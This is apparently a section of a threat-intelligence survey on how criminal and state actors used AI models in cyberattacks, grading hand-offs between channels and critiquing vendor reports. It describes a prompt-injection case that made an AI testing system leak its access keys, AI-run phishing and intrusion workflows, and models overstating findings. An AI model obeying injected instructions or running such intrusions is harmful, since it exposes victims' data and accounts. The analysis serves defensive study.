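Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a fuller use of AI in ATHR, a platform on sale to criminals in 2026 that costs $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The buyer emails a false security alert with a phone number. When the target calls, an AI voice follows a ten-part script about suspicious account activity and asks for a six-digit verification code, while fake login pages collect the target's password. Such codes usually expire quickly, so the attacker has to use the code almost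 at once. Abnormal AI doesn't say whether a person or a program enters it, and it doesn't link ATHR to ShinyHunters.

In all these accounts, the AI's documented work ends with the conversation. None describes a voice agent logging in to the company's network with what an employee told it, searching the victim's files or sending the ransom demand.

### GTG-50014: affiliates of ShinyHunters

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a view of such crimes from inside the AI accounts. GTG-50014 is its label for several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used their own tools and routines. Anthropic concludes from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same overall operation. They worked in three channels:

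- networks, through stolen logins and software flaws
- people, through deceptive calls and emails, and later through extortion
- money, through the sale of stolen card records and, by one attacker's account, rewards for reporting flaws

Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords left in the code. The system sent working credentials to a Telegram group as it found them. The affiliates also tricked employees by phone and email. Anthropic attributes the deception to "the actor" and does not say whether Claude wrote the messages, spoke on the calls or used the resulting logins.

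The most heavily automated episode involved access tokens, which keep users logged in without a password. An affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied over 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* used these figures as its main example of AI shortening criminal timelines.

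The tokens were logins taken from one network for use in others, and they could have opened many accounts. The attack spread from one organisation to dozens but stayed within the network channel, so there is no hand-off between channels to grade. Anthropic doesn't say what the affiliate did with the tokens afterwards.

Extortion did bring in a second channel. At a technology provider, the operators stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Anthropic attributes that step only to "the operators". Elsewhere, it describes affiliates giving the AI a general goal, such as using a credential or retrieving data, and leaving it to examine the system, write scripts and summarise the results. The affiliates often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. This is good evidence that Claude ran much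 of the theft, but not that it carried out the threat. For GTG-2002, by contrast, Anthropic said that Claude had written the ransom notes.

Reporting on the wider group gives some reason to think people managed the extortion. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026), FBI investigators believe that at least one executive at an American consulting firm helped run a website used to press nearly 100 hacked organisations to negotiate. The FBI estimates that the group made more than $70 million in 2026, up to October. Nobody has said publicly whether the victims in Anthropic's cases were on that site.

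The criminals who break into a network may not be the ones who publish the stolen data. Okta, which sells login software, followed a crew whose victims appeared on the ShinyHunters leak site between one and 28 days after the crew registered fake web addresses to target them. *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Okta thinks the crew and the site's operators may have had an agreement. The site closed after two arrests in September, but the crew kept preparing attacks for weeks with no obvious place to publish. Then a new site called Inception began listing organisations the crew had targeted. If the crew and the site were separate businesses, the stolen data reached the extortion stage through a deal between people, regardless of how much AI either side used.

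The money channel is harder to follow. The French-speaking operator ran a shop that sold stolen card records, and used an AI access key stolen from a victim to keep developing it. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to researchers who report security flaws. It is not stated whether Claude prepared or submitted the bounty reports.

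### GTG-50020: hotel data and identity checks

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic says the actor sought the money through extortion or by selling the data on criminal forums, so the sum may have been a ransom demand, an asking price or both. Anthropic does not say who set the sum or who contacted the victim or the buyers.

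The operation also targeted people and their accounts. Financial services often require customers to prove their identity, for example by uploading a passport. GTG-50020 sent victims to imitation websites that relayed them through a service's real identity check. As victims completed the check, the actor captured their documents and the approved session. Anthropic says the actor then used that session "from their machines" to enter the service.

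The plainest reading is that the human operator carried out the hand-off from the deceived person to the account. Some doubt remains, because a coding agent also runs on its operator's machine and could have done this itself. Anthropic doesn't name the services, so the hand-off could have led to financial accounts or only to other online accounts.

A separate system created false accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. Bots filled in the sign-up forms, read the confirmation emails and completed automated identity checks. The actor kept the verified accounts for later operations. Anthropic reports no fraud committed with them, so there is no documented hand-off from account creation to fraud. Anthropic also doesn't state whether Claude operated the bots or only helped to write them.

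GTG-50020 later targeted AI companies. It hid instructions in material that one company's automated testing system would process, which caused the system to reveal its access keys. The episode belongs to the network channel, despite its resemblance to deception, because the target was software. The actor's setup then switched automatically to the stolen keys and continued its attacks at the victim's expense. A follow-on campaign reached roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It sought access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

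The most automatic transfer in this case moved a stolen key from one computer system to another. A transfer in the extortion part of the case would have counted as a crossing, but Anthropic gives only the price and the amount of data for that part.

### GTG-20006: phishing, hotel Wi-Fi and messaging accounts

The clearest of the three crossings is in Anthropic's espionage case, where the channels were people and networks. GTG-20006, an actor that Anthropic connects to the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic reports no demand for money.

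The actor got in mainly through a form of phishing that tricks people into approving someone else's login. Anthropic says the actor used AI to build and operate the platform for these campaigns. AI-driven workflows chose and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the messages and monitored for successful compromises. Once the actor had access, AI carried out parts of the intrusions directly, including running commands and collecting credentials, "under the actor's direction". It also helped register the actor's devices in victims' systems to keep that access.

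AI ran the whole process that turned a person's mistake into network access, so the link is model-carried. The human operator mainly edited the written instructions that drove the workflows. Because those instructions covered the route from deceptive message to compromised account, the model didn't choose to cross from people to the network.

Some uncertainty remains even here, because Anthropic describes the process in general and doesn't follow one message to one mailbox. Ordinary software on the platform may have completed the login, while Claude maintained the software and worked with the results. In that case, that software would have made the crossing when the victim approved the login, although AI would still have been running the system around it.

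AI's role in the hand-offs is less clear in the hotel operation. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests and redirected the guests' connections to its own servers, where it used fake prompts to try to get them to install spyware. It then combined the hotels' guest records with data from infected devices to choose further targets, especially people connected with Ukraine. The operation involved at least three hand-offs: from the hotels' systems to the guests, from the deceived guests to their devices, and from the stolen data to the people chosen as new targets. Anthropic says that AI was used at every point in the operation, but it attributes the actions to "the actor" throughout and does not say who or what made each hand-off.

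The same actor took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Messaging accounts are part of the network channel, so copying the conversations was another theft within that channel. Using them to deceive or pressure someone would have crossed into another channel, but Anthropic doesn't report that the actor did this.

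The table brings together the hand-offs in the four operations.

| Operation | Hand-off | Channels | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters, 2025 | Phone call to Salesforce access | People to networks | Human callers | Operator-carried |
| ShinyHunters, 2025 | Stolen records to ransom demand | Networks to people | The extortionists, possibly a partner group | Operator-carried |
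| GTG-50014 | Calls and phishing to company logins | People to networks | "The actor"; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50014 | Stolen data to public pressure | Networks to people | "The operators"; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50014 | Security flaw to bounty payment | Networks to money | Claimed by the attacker; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50020 | Stolen data to demand or sale | Networks to people or money | Not stated | Not stated |
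| GTG-50020 | Captured identity check to account | People to accounts | The actor, from its own machines | Operator-carried, with some doubt |
| GTG-20006 | Phishing message to mailbox | People to networks | A platform that AI operated for the actor | Model-carried |
| GTG-20006 | Hotel systems to guests | Networks to people | "The actor"; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-20006 | Deceived guests to their devices | People to networks | "The actor"; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |
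| GTG-20006 | Guests' data to further targeting | Networks to people | "The actor"; Claude's part not stated | Not stated |

### The physical channel

Extortion groups already threaten people physically, and the known cases involve human decisions. Larsen and colleagues report that, in severe cases, the BlackFile group made false emergency calls to send armed police to company staff. Dutch media reported that a ShinyHunters suspect had allegedly ordered two murders after being arrested in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity, which relays the allegation, found no sign that anyone had carried them out. Neither account mentions AI in connection with these acts.

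AI could also reach the physical world through equipment that computers control. In Anthropic's GTG-50014 case, attackers who had broken into an energy company said they could remotely adjust the current delivered by electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic presents this as the criminals' claim, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate. Anthropic doesn't report that the attackers changed the current on any charger, which would have been a crossing from networks to the physical world.

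GTG-20006 gained access to live video from people's cameras, which let the spies observe the physical world. The operation would have crossed into the physical world only if someone had acted on what they saw, for example by following a person or attacking a building, and Anthropic reports no such act.

The nearest documented attempt was at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an unknown attacker who used commercial AI tools to identify and target the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Dragos was helping Gambit Security investigate a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models.

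Smart Water Magazine reports that the attacker compromised the utility's office network in January 2026 and then tried to reach the control systems from there. The attempt failed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work in the wider campaign, although the attackers broke into several of the other organisations by hand.

It is unclear whether Claude or the attacker first thought of attacking the control systems. Claw Times, a small website, says Dragos found that Claude identified them as a valuable target without being told to look for them. Dragos itself says the attacker used AI to identify and target them, which is consistent with that account but also with the attacker having asked for such systems from the start. Even if Claude proposed the attack, neither the proposal nor a successful break-in would have carried the operation from computer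 networks into the physical world. That would have required somebody to alter a pump, a valve or some other physical process.

In December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes the danger as breaches of computer systems and theft of sensitive data. The sectors include government and law enforcement, so an attack on "infrastructure" may be an attack on an office database. None of these accounts documents an AI model carrying a network attack through to a physical effect, although warnings about "critical infrastructure" can give the impression that physical attacks have already happened.

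### What changed after 2025

In the 2025 cases, AI came closest to linking channels after a theft, when Claude wrote ransom notes based on the files GTG-2002 had stolen. The strongest link in the 2026 cases comes at the start of an attack, where GTG-20006 used AI to gain network access through deceived people. This link may be easier to automate, because a successful phishing message produces a working login that a program can test and use immediately. After an extortion demand, the victim may stay silent, haggle or call the police, and someone has to decide how to respond.

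GTG-2002's operator seems to have guided Claude from session to session, while GTG-20006's mostly revised instructions that the agents then followed for many targets. This second operator had still asked for each crossing, but perhaps days earlier and without knowing which victim it would involve. An AI company looking for the request may therefore find it in a reusable instruction file and see nothing suspicious typed on the day of the attack.

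The cases also combine crimes that Anthropic's August 2025 report attributed to unconnected people. GTG-50020 had its own intrusion tools, supply of false accounts and method of capturing identity checks. Having all three would make it easier for one operator to use AI to pass results between them. Anthropic doesn't report that GTG-50020 did this, and the accounts it was storing had not yet been used in any reported fraud.

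Moving money remains the least documented step. Anthropic lists direct financial theft among the ways GTG-50014 profited, but describes no transfer that Claude made. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI's December advice included having a person sign off on payments. That would put a human check between network access and the movement of money, even if AI had carried out every earlier step.

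Stolen AI keys make all these links harder to trace. An attacker used one key taken during the GTG-50014 intrusions for roughly three weeks, compromising a French retail chain and continuing to work against an earlier victim in that time. The AI company's records would have shown that activity under the key owner's name. An investigator could find the deceptive message in one account and the intrusion that followed in another, with no evidence in either that the same operator was behind both.

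## Checking the reports against outside evidence

Most of the grades so far depend on an AI company's description of logs that only the company can read. Outsiders can still test a threat report in five ways:

- **Named victims.** A named organisation can confirm or deny a break-in, and readers can match it to a known breach.
- **Indicators of compromise.** Other organisations can search their own records for technical traces, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint.
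- **A second observer.** Another organisation may have seen the same activity from a different position, for example on a victim's machines.
- **Dated corrections.** Readers can see which claims did not hold up if the publisher marks what it changed and when.
- **The publisher's interests.** A publisher that gains from a dramatic finding may exaggerate it. This is a reason to check the claim, not evidence that it is false.

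Outsiders can use named victims and indicators of compromise to confirm that an attack took place, but they can seldom tell from these what AI did in it. They would need to see the attacker's exchanges with the model, or the files the attacker produced with it.

### Criticism of the November 2025 report

Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise in its report on GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran its attacks through Claude Code. It described the group's tools only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers.

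The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, that security products could already detect them, and that defenders had no intelligence to act on because "there's nothing in the report". A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in the technology publication The Stack, listed what a threat report normally contains: web domains, file fingerprints, details of phishing emails, the names of the attackers' tools and recommendations. A company can use those details to search its old records for signs of the group.

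Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how the agents worked together, where the model made things up, how often people stepped in and how reliable the results were. Indicators would have met Beaumont's objection but would not have answered any of these questions. Anthropic partly answered some of them with its list of approval points and two timed examples, but it gave no error rate and published no prompts or code.

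Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

Anthropic has a commercial interest. In the same report, it urges security teams to try AI for defence and says its own investigators used Claude extensively. But it also admits that a customer used its product to break into government agencies, which works against that interest. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on openly released models. In the quoted remarks, neither critic identifies a false statement in the report.

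The Stack describes an earlier Anthropic claim that gives a better reason for caution. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote in a post that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its fix, and Clinton replied that the post was for a non-expert audience. Anthropic was more careful about GTG-1002 and itself reported that Claude had invented results, but outsiders still have to trust its judgement about which results were real.

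The 80–90% figure is the share of tactical work attributed to AI, not a success rate. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, misread it when he asked why the models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted when other users got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. According to heise online, experts broadly agree that AI can speed up hacking work but disagree about how much of it an AI can do alone.

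Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen, but they may have found Claude better for the job. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence for attributing the attacks to China, so outsiders can't settle this.

Klein also answered the complaint about indicators. He said Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. If so, only those recipients could have used the indicators to protect themselves and their customers. CyberScoop quotes no recipient that had checked them against its own records.

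### What Anthropic corrected, and what it left alone

Anthropic corrected Claude's request rate in a note added to the announcement and dated 14 November 2025. If the true rate was five requests per second, the original "thousands" per second overstated it at least 400-fold. The full report gives the lower rate but has no correction note, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed the report too or had it right from the start.

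The two documents also differ on how often Claude exaggerated or fabricated results, which the note doesn't mention. The full report says Claude "frequently overstated findings", while the announcement says it "occasionally" made up credentials or presented public information as secret. Someone who read only the announcement would think Claude was a more reliable attacker than the full report suggests.

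In November 2025, Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible for the campaign. In its September 2026 report, it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". It may not have changed its mind, since it uses "suspected" for state-linked groups throughout that report.

A correction can also change what kind of event a report describes. In 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, and one of its researchers believed it was already in circulation. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the software came from academics. There was no criminal campaign behind the samples, though ESET maintained that they were still the first of their kind.

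### A repeated passage in the August 2025 report

Close reading can expose a gap in a report even without outside evidence. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes the synthetic-identity service with the same list of techniques, impact paragraph and criminal profile it uses for the card shop, word for word. The techniques concern software for checking cards, not creating identities, and the profile says that the actor "operated a carding service".

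Without the repeated text, the synthetic-identity case is one sentence, in which Anthropic says that someone launched such a service and used Claude "for various components" of it. The repetition probably happened because someone pasted in the wrong text during layout. The contents page also places all four fraud cases one page too late. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic hasn't documented it. Even so, Anthropic counts the case as evidence of a fraud supply chain, and its executive summary lists creating false identities among the uses of AI in fraud.

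On a smaller scale, the case of the forum member who sorted stolen browser data repeats a sentence from an earlier case about a malware developer. The sentence credits the person with refining "evasion techniques", which fits the malware developer but makes little sense for a system that ranks websites.

Other cases in the August report are easier to check. In one, GTG-5004, a criminal based in the UK, used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic names the forums the seller used, gives the seller's site and email address, and reproduces an advert from 17 January 2025. Outsiders could use these details to confirm that the product was on sale, but not that Claude had helped to write it.

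In the malware developer's case, Anthropic says samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Most of these reports lack this kind of link between a model's output and a record outside the company. However, Anthropic did not publish the file fingerprints that would have let others find the samples.

### When attackers leave their files exposed

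In early 2026, two investigations gave outsiders a direct view of attackers using AI. The first began when Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found publicly accessible material containing extensive Claude conversations from attacks on Mexican government bodies. According to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal (2026), the victims Gambit named include the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they had banned the attacker's accounts, which supports Gambit's findings.

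Because Gambit named the victims, they could dispute its claim. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. Either could have missed an intrusion or preferred not to admit one.

Gambit reported the theft of documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives the figure as "195 million identities", but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records presumably include companies, people who have died or duplicates.

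The conversations confirm that an AI model can do much of the work of a real intrusion. According to Gambit, Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks, though it refused some requests and objected when the attacker wanted logs deleted. The attacker also asked Claude where else to find government identities, which suggests that some targets came from the model's answers. But Claude also produced thousands of reports for the human operator on what to attack next, so a person was still reading and directing the work. Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker did with the stolen identities, so there is no evidence here of a hand-off to another attack channel.

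Dragos then examined more than 350 files from the water utility intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. According to SecurityWeek's summary, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the victims' data and produced structured reports. But OpenAI had told Bloomberg that its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be true if the models refused openly malicious requests but accepted data processing that looked harmless. Anyone relying on OpenAI's statement alone would still conclude that its models had contributed nothing.

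Dragos reviewed material that Gambit had recovered, so its assessment was a second analysis of the same evidence. It still narrowed the claims, because it found no sign that the attempt on the control systems had succeeded. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it published its first findings alongside the announcement of $61 million in funding.

The second investigation came from Amazon. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who had left AI-written attack plans, source code and victims' settings on an open server. The attacker broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The AI-written plans included time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, with working credentials,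 and asked how to reach more machines.

The files also recorded failures, which Anthropic's reports mostly leave out. Many planned break-ins failed because the victims had updated their software or closed the connections the attacks needed. In the final notes on one victim, the attacker described its main systems as "well-protected". AWS concludes that the attacker could run the AI's commands but struggled when a network differed from the plan.

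Amazon recognised AI-written code partly by its style, such as comments that merely repeat a function's name. This evidence is indirect, because a careless human programmer could write the same way. The attack plans and the submitted network layout are stronger evidence.

Amazon also published two internet addresses that the attacker had used, with dates, but warned that such indicators have limited value against someone who relies on common security tools. GTG-1002 relied on common tools too, so publishing its indicators might have helped defenders less than Beaumont's criticism implies. Companies could still have searched their records for a published address.

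Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, did not name the AI services involved. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, which draws on the security blog Cyber and Ramen, identifies Claude and DeepSeek. The article describes a program that sent the models information from victims' networks during live intrusions and received attack plans in return.

Without access to such files, a security firm has to infer the use of AI. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's November report with one that the security firm Volexity published a month earlier about a group it tracks as UTA0388. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, based on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense, but it conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It also supplied indicators that readers could use to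 check the attacks. Anthropic could observe the AI use directly, but its report gave readers no way to check the attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly combines the two. For GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that targeted hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, the report lists indicators, names the malware and gives one operator's online handle. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the method was in use, but it doesn't confirm what Claude did. Anthropic also published its account after Microsoft's, so the two aren't blind confirmations of each other.

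Outside investigators have since found attackers using AI for the kind of data triage that Anthropic described in the GTG-2002 extortion case. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers Gambit's study of three unrelated attackers, including a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations in late June 2026. Across the three cases, attackers used AI to pick out valuable business information, among other tasks. The study makes Anthropic's account more plausible but can't verify it, because it examines different attacks from a year later.

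These published findings from attackers' own files confirm that AI can plan and carry out stages of an attack within the network channel, often with a person directing it. None of them describes a model delivering a threat or moving money.

### The withdrawn 80 percent statistic

One widely repeated figure failed almost every check. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups. The working paper came from a cybersecurity programme at the MIT Sloan business school, and two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

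The paper's tables contain enough data to reproduce the calculation. The total of 2,811 is exactly the number of attacks by ten groups in 2024, and the 2,272 are all the attacks by eight of those groups.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
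| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | A website's prediction of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | A security firm's account of a detected attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | A notice about one victim |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes | A report on the group's alleged use of AI |
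| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** | |

The percentage is therefore the share of ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. It isn't a share of all ransomware attacks, because it leaves out every other group.

Siegel and colleagues also labelled whole groups as AI-enabled instead of examining each attack. They classed LockBit as AI-enabled and so counted all 815 of its attacks, whether or not anyone had used AI in them. The labels had little support. Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, found that none of the US government advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. The four groups covered by those advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%).

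The paper also treats ordinary automation as AI. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as "AI-powered". The REvil group set ransoms according to a victim's finances, and the paper presents this as a feature of AI-powered ransomware. However, human extortionists can do the same by reading stolen financial records, as LockBit's did.

The trade press made the claim stronger. In *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), Sivesind wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that criminals were deploying agents to run whole campaigns. Beaumont and other researchers criticized the MIT Sloan paper the following month. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the school withdrew the paper after the criticism. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

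## Estimating what the AI added

The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper labelled whole ransomware groups as AI-enabled. Even if every label had been right, the paper couldn't have shown that AI made the groups' attacks faster, larger or more successful. Showing that requires estimating uplift, which is what an attacker achieved with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which argues for measuring uplift directly, compares the AI user with someone who has the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available.

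The estimate can depend on what the AI is compared with. If a criminal's coding agent checks 5,000 internet addresses in an hour, the AI seems to have added a great deal compared with checking them by hand, which might take weeks. But free scanning programs already do this job, and compared with running one, the agent may have saved only the time needed to learn the program. CyberScoop reports that Easterly asked which of GTG-1002's tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done "with standard tooling".

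Uplift can take four forms:

- speed: the same attack takes less time
- scale: the same people attack more victims
- skill: an attacker does something that experts could already do but this attacker could not
- new ability: an attacker does something that nobody could do before

Speed often leads to scale, because an operator who finishes sooner can start on another victim. But a gain in skill doesn't imply an ability that is new to criminals in general. A beginner who suddenly produces working ransomware has gained a lot of skill, even though other criminals have been writing ransomware for decades.

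### How OpenAI and Anthropic read their cases

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to existing ways of working. It drew on more than 40 networks of accounts that it had disrupted since February 2024, including scam and propaganda networks as well as hacking ones. One group of Chinese-language operators used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and repair their malware. OpenAI thought the operators had probably gained fewer language errors, faster routine code and quicker fixes when something failed. They still made basic mistakes, leaving implausible contact details in their email signatures and protecting their malware's traffic with a single fixed key.

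Anthropic concluded from its August cases that one operator with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team, and that people with few technical skills had done work that would previously have required years of training. In November, Klein told CyberScoop that GTG-1002's campaign would have taken "a team of about 10 folks" without AI.

Klein's estimate expresses a gain in scale as labour saved. It is an experienced investigator's judgement, but Klein didn't say how Anthropic reached it, how long the ten people would have needed, what software they would have had or how many people the group employed. There was probably more than one, because Anthropic describes operators taking over from one another. If there were five, AI halved the team. The estimate also doesn't measure how successful the attacks were. The group got into only a handful of about 30 targets, and ten experienced hackers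 might have attacked fewer organisations and broken into more of them.

Saade, the Cisco researcher, accepted that Claude had given the group speed and scale. She asked whether that was enough to make hackers choose language models over other automation, given the models' limitations, and whether agents would also make attacks more sophisticated. Readers can't answer the first question from Anthropic's account because it includes no comparison with a conventional automated attack.

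The two companies disagree less than their summaries suggest. OpenAI ruled out new abilities, while Anthropic claimed gains in scale and skill. OpenAI's report describes people making new tools, including malware, but found that those tools gave them no abilities beyond what was publicly available. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* blurred this distinction with a headline saying that attackers used the company's models to be efficient and "not make new tools".

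The companies also saw different activities. OpenAI says its models "were not used to execute any threat actor tooling" in the case of the Russian-speaking malware developer, who probably used the code elsewhere. In Anthropic's two main cases, Claude ran commands inside victims' networks. A company that sees only requests for code is unlikely to notice that one person is doing work that would otherwise take a team. The Chinese-language operators had looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead.

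One of Anthropic's less prominent August cases resembles those in OpenAI's report. Over nine months, a Chinese-speaking attacker used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst while apparently breaking into Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. The attacker used Claude for 12 of the 14 goals in the ATT&CK catalogue, but already had expertise in several operating systems, web applications and databases. The two companies' readings therefore differ partly because they chose to emphasise different cases.

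OpenAI and Anthropic use different standards to judge whether AI added skill. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the Russian-speaking developer anything unavailable from public sources. By that standard, someone who can't follow a public textbook on encryption gains nothing when a model writes the encryption code, while by Anthropic's standard that person has skipped years of training. Anthropic's standard is closer to the definition of uplift, which concerns what a particular attacker could have done without AI, but it requires evidence of that attacker's abilities before using AI.

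### AI-written malware as a test of skill

Malware is a useful test because someone can run it and see whether it works. GTG-5004, the UK-based ransomware seller in Anthropic's August report, offered a basic ransomware program ($400), a full kit with a console for managing victims ($800), and a tool for hiding programs from security software ($1,200). The malware became more sophisticated as the seller kept prompting Claude for improvements.

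Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently couldn't write the encryption, use the inner workings of Windows or fix faults without Claude. If so, the seller gained a great deal of skill. But a competent programmer may also ask an AI to write everything, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the seller needed Claude or just found it convenient. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking malware developer knew Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

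Anthropic calls GTG-5004's malware capable, but it reports no buyer, victim or ransom. Even without AI, someone who couldn't write ransomware could already obtain it by becoming an affiliate of a group such as LockBit. AI's main effect may have been to let this seller supply ransomware instead of having to get it from others. Any buyers gained much less, unless the product was cheaper or easier to get than the alternatives.

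The developer in OpenAI's report, who worked on programs for controlling other people's computers and stealing their passwords, was probably more skilled. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were for chores such as generating passwords in bulk. The developer kept returning to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. The most likely gain is speed, though OpenAI gives no figures for how long the work took or would have taken without ChatGPT.

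Comparing the same attacker before and after it started using AI is more informative. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, had moved from public hacking tools to custom malware and was using Gemini for research to support that work. Google calls the change an evolution in the group's capability. New staff or more money could also explain it, so the change can't be attributed to Gemini alone.

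Using Gemini also harmed the group, which asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's operations. An estimate of uplift should subtract such losses, which attackers working offline would have avoided.

### Malware that calls a model while running

In the cases above, the developer consulted AI while writing the malware. Other malware contacts a model after reaching a computer. Google's November 2025 report covers several such programs, including PromptLock, which was thought to be criminal ransomware but came from a university.

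| Program | Purpose | What it used a model for | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Install itself and spread through shared and removable drives | Rewriting its own code to avoid recognition | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Copy documents and details of the computer | Writing the commands that collected them | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steal software developers' login tokens | Searching the computer for other secrets | Observed in operations |
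| PromptLock | Demonstrate AI-driven ransomware | Writing code to examine, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

PROMPTFLUX, a program meant to rewrite itself on victims' computers, was still in development, though Google's summary could give the impression that malware was already doing this. Its author had switched off the self-updating function, and the program couldn't yet compromise a device or network.

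APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it queried a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download) for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. It then ran those commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

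APT28 could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands into the program itself, as malware authors normally do. Having a model generate them might make copies of the program harder to recognise, but the program can then also fail if the model's host cuts off access or the model returns a faulty command. Google doesn't report that PROMPTSTEAL stole more than conventional malware would have.

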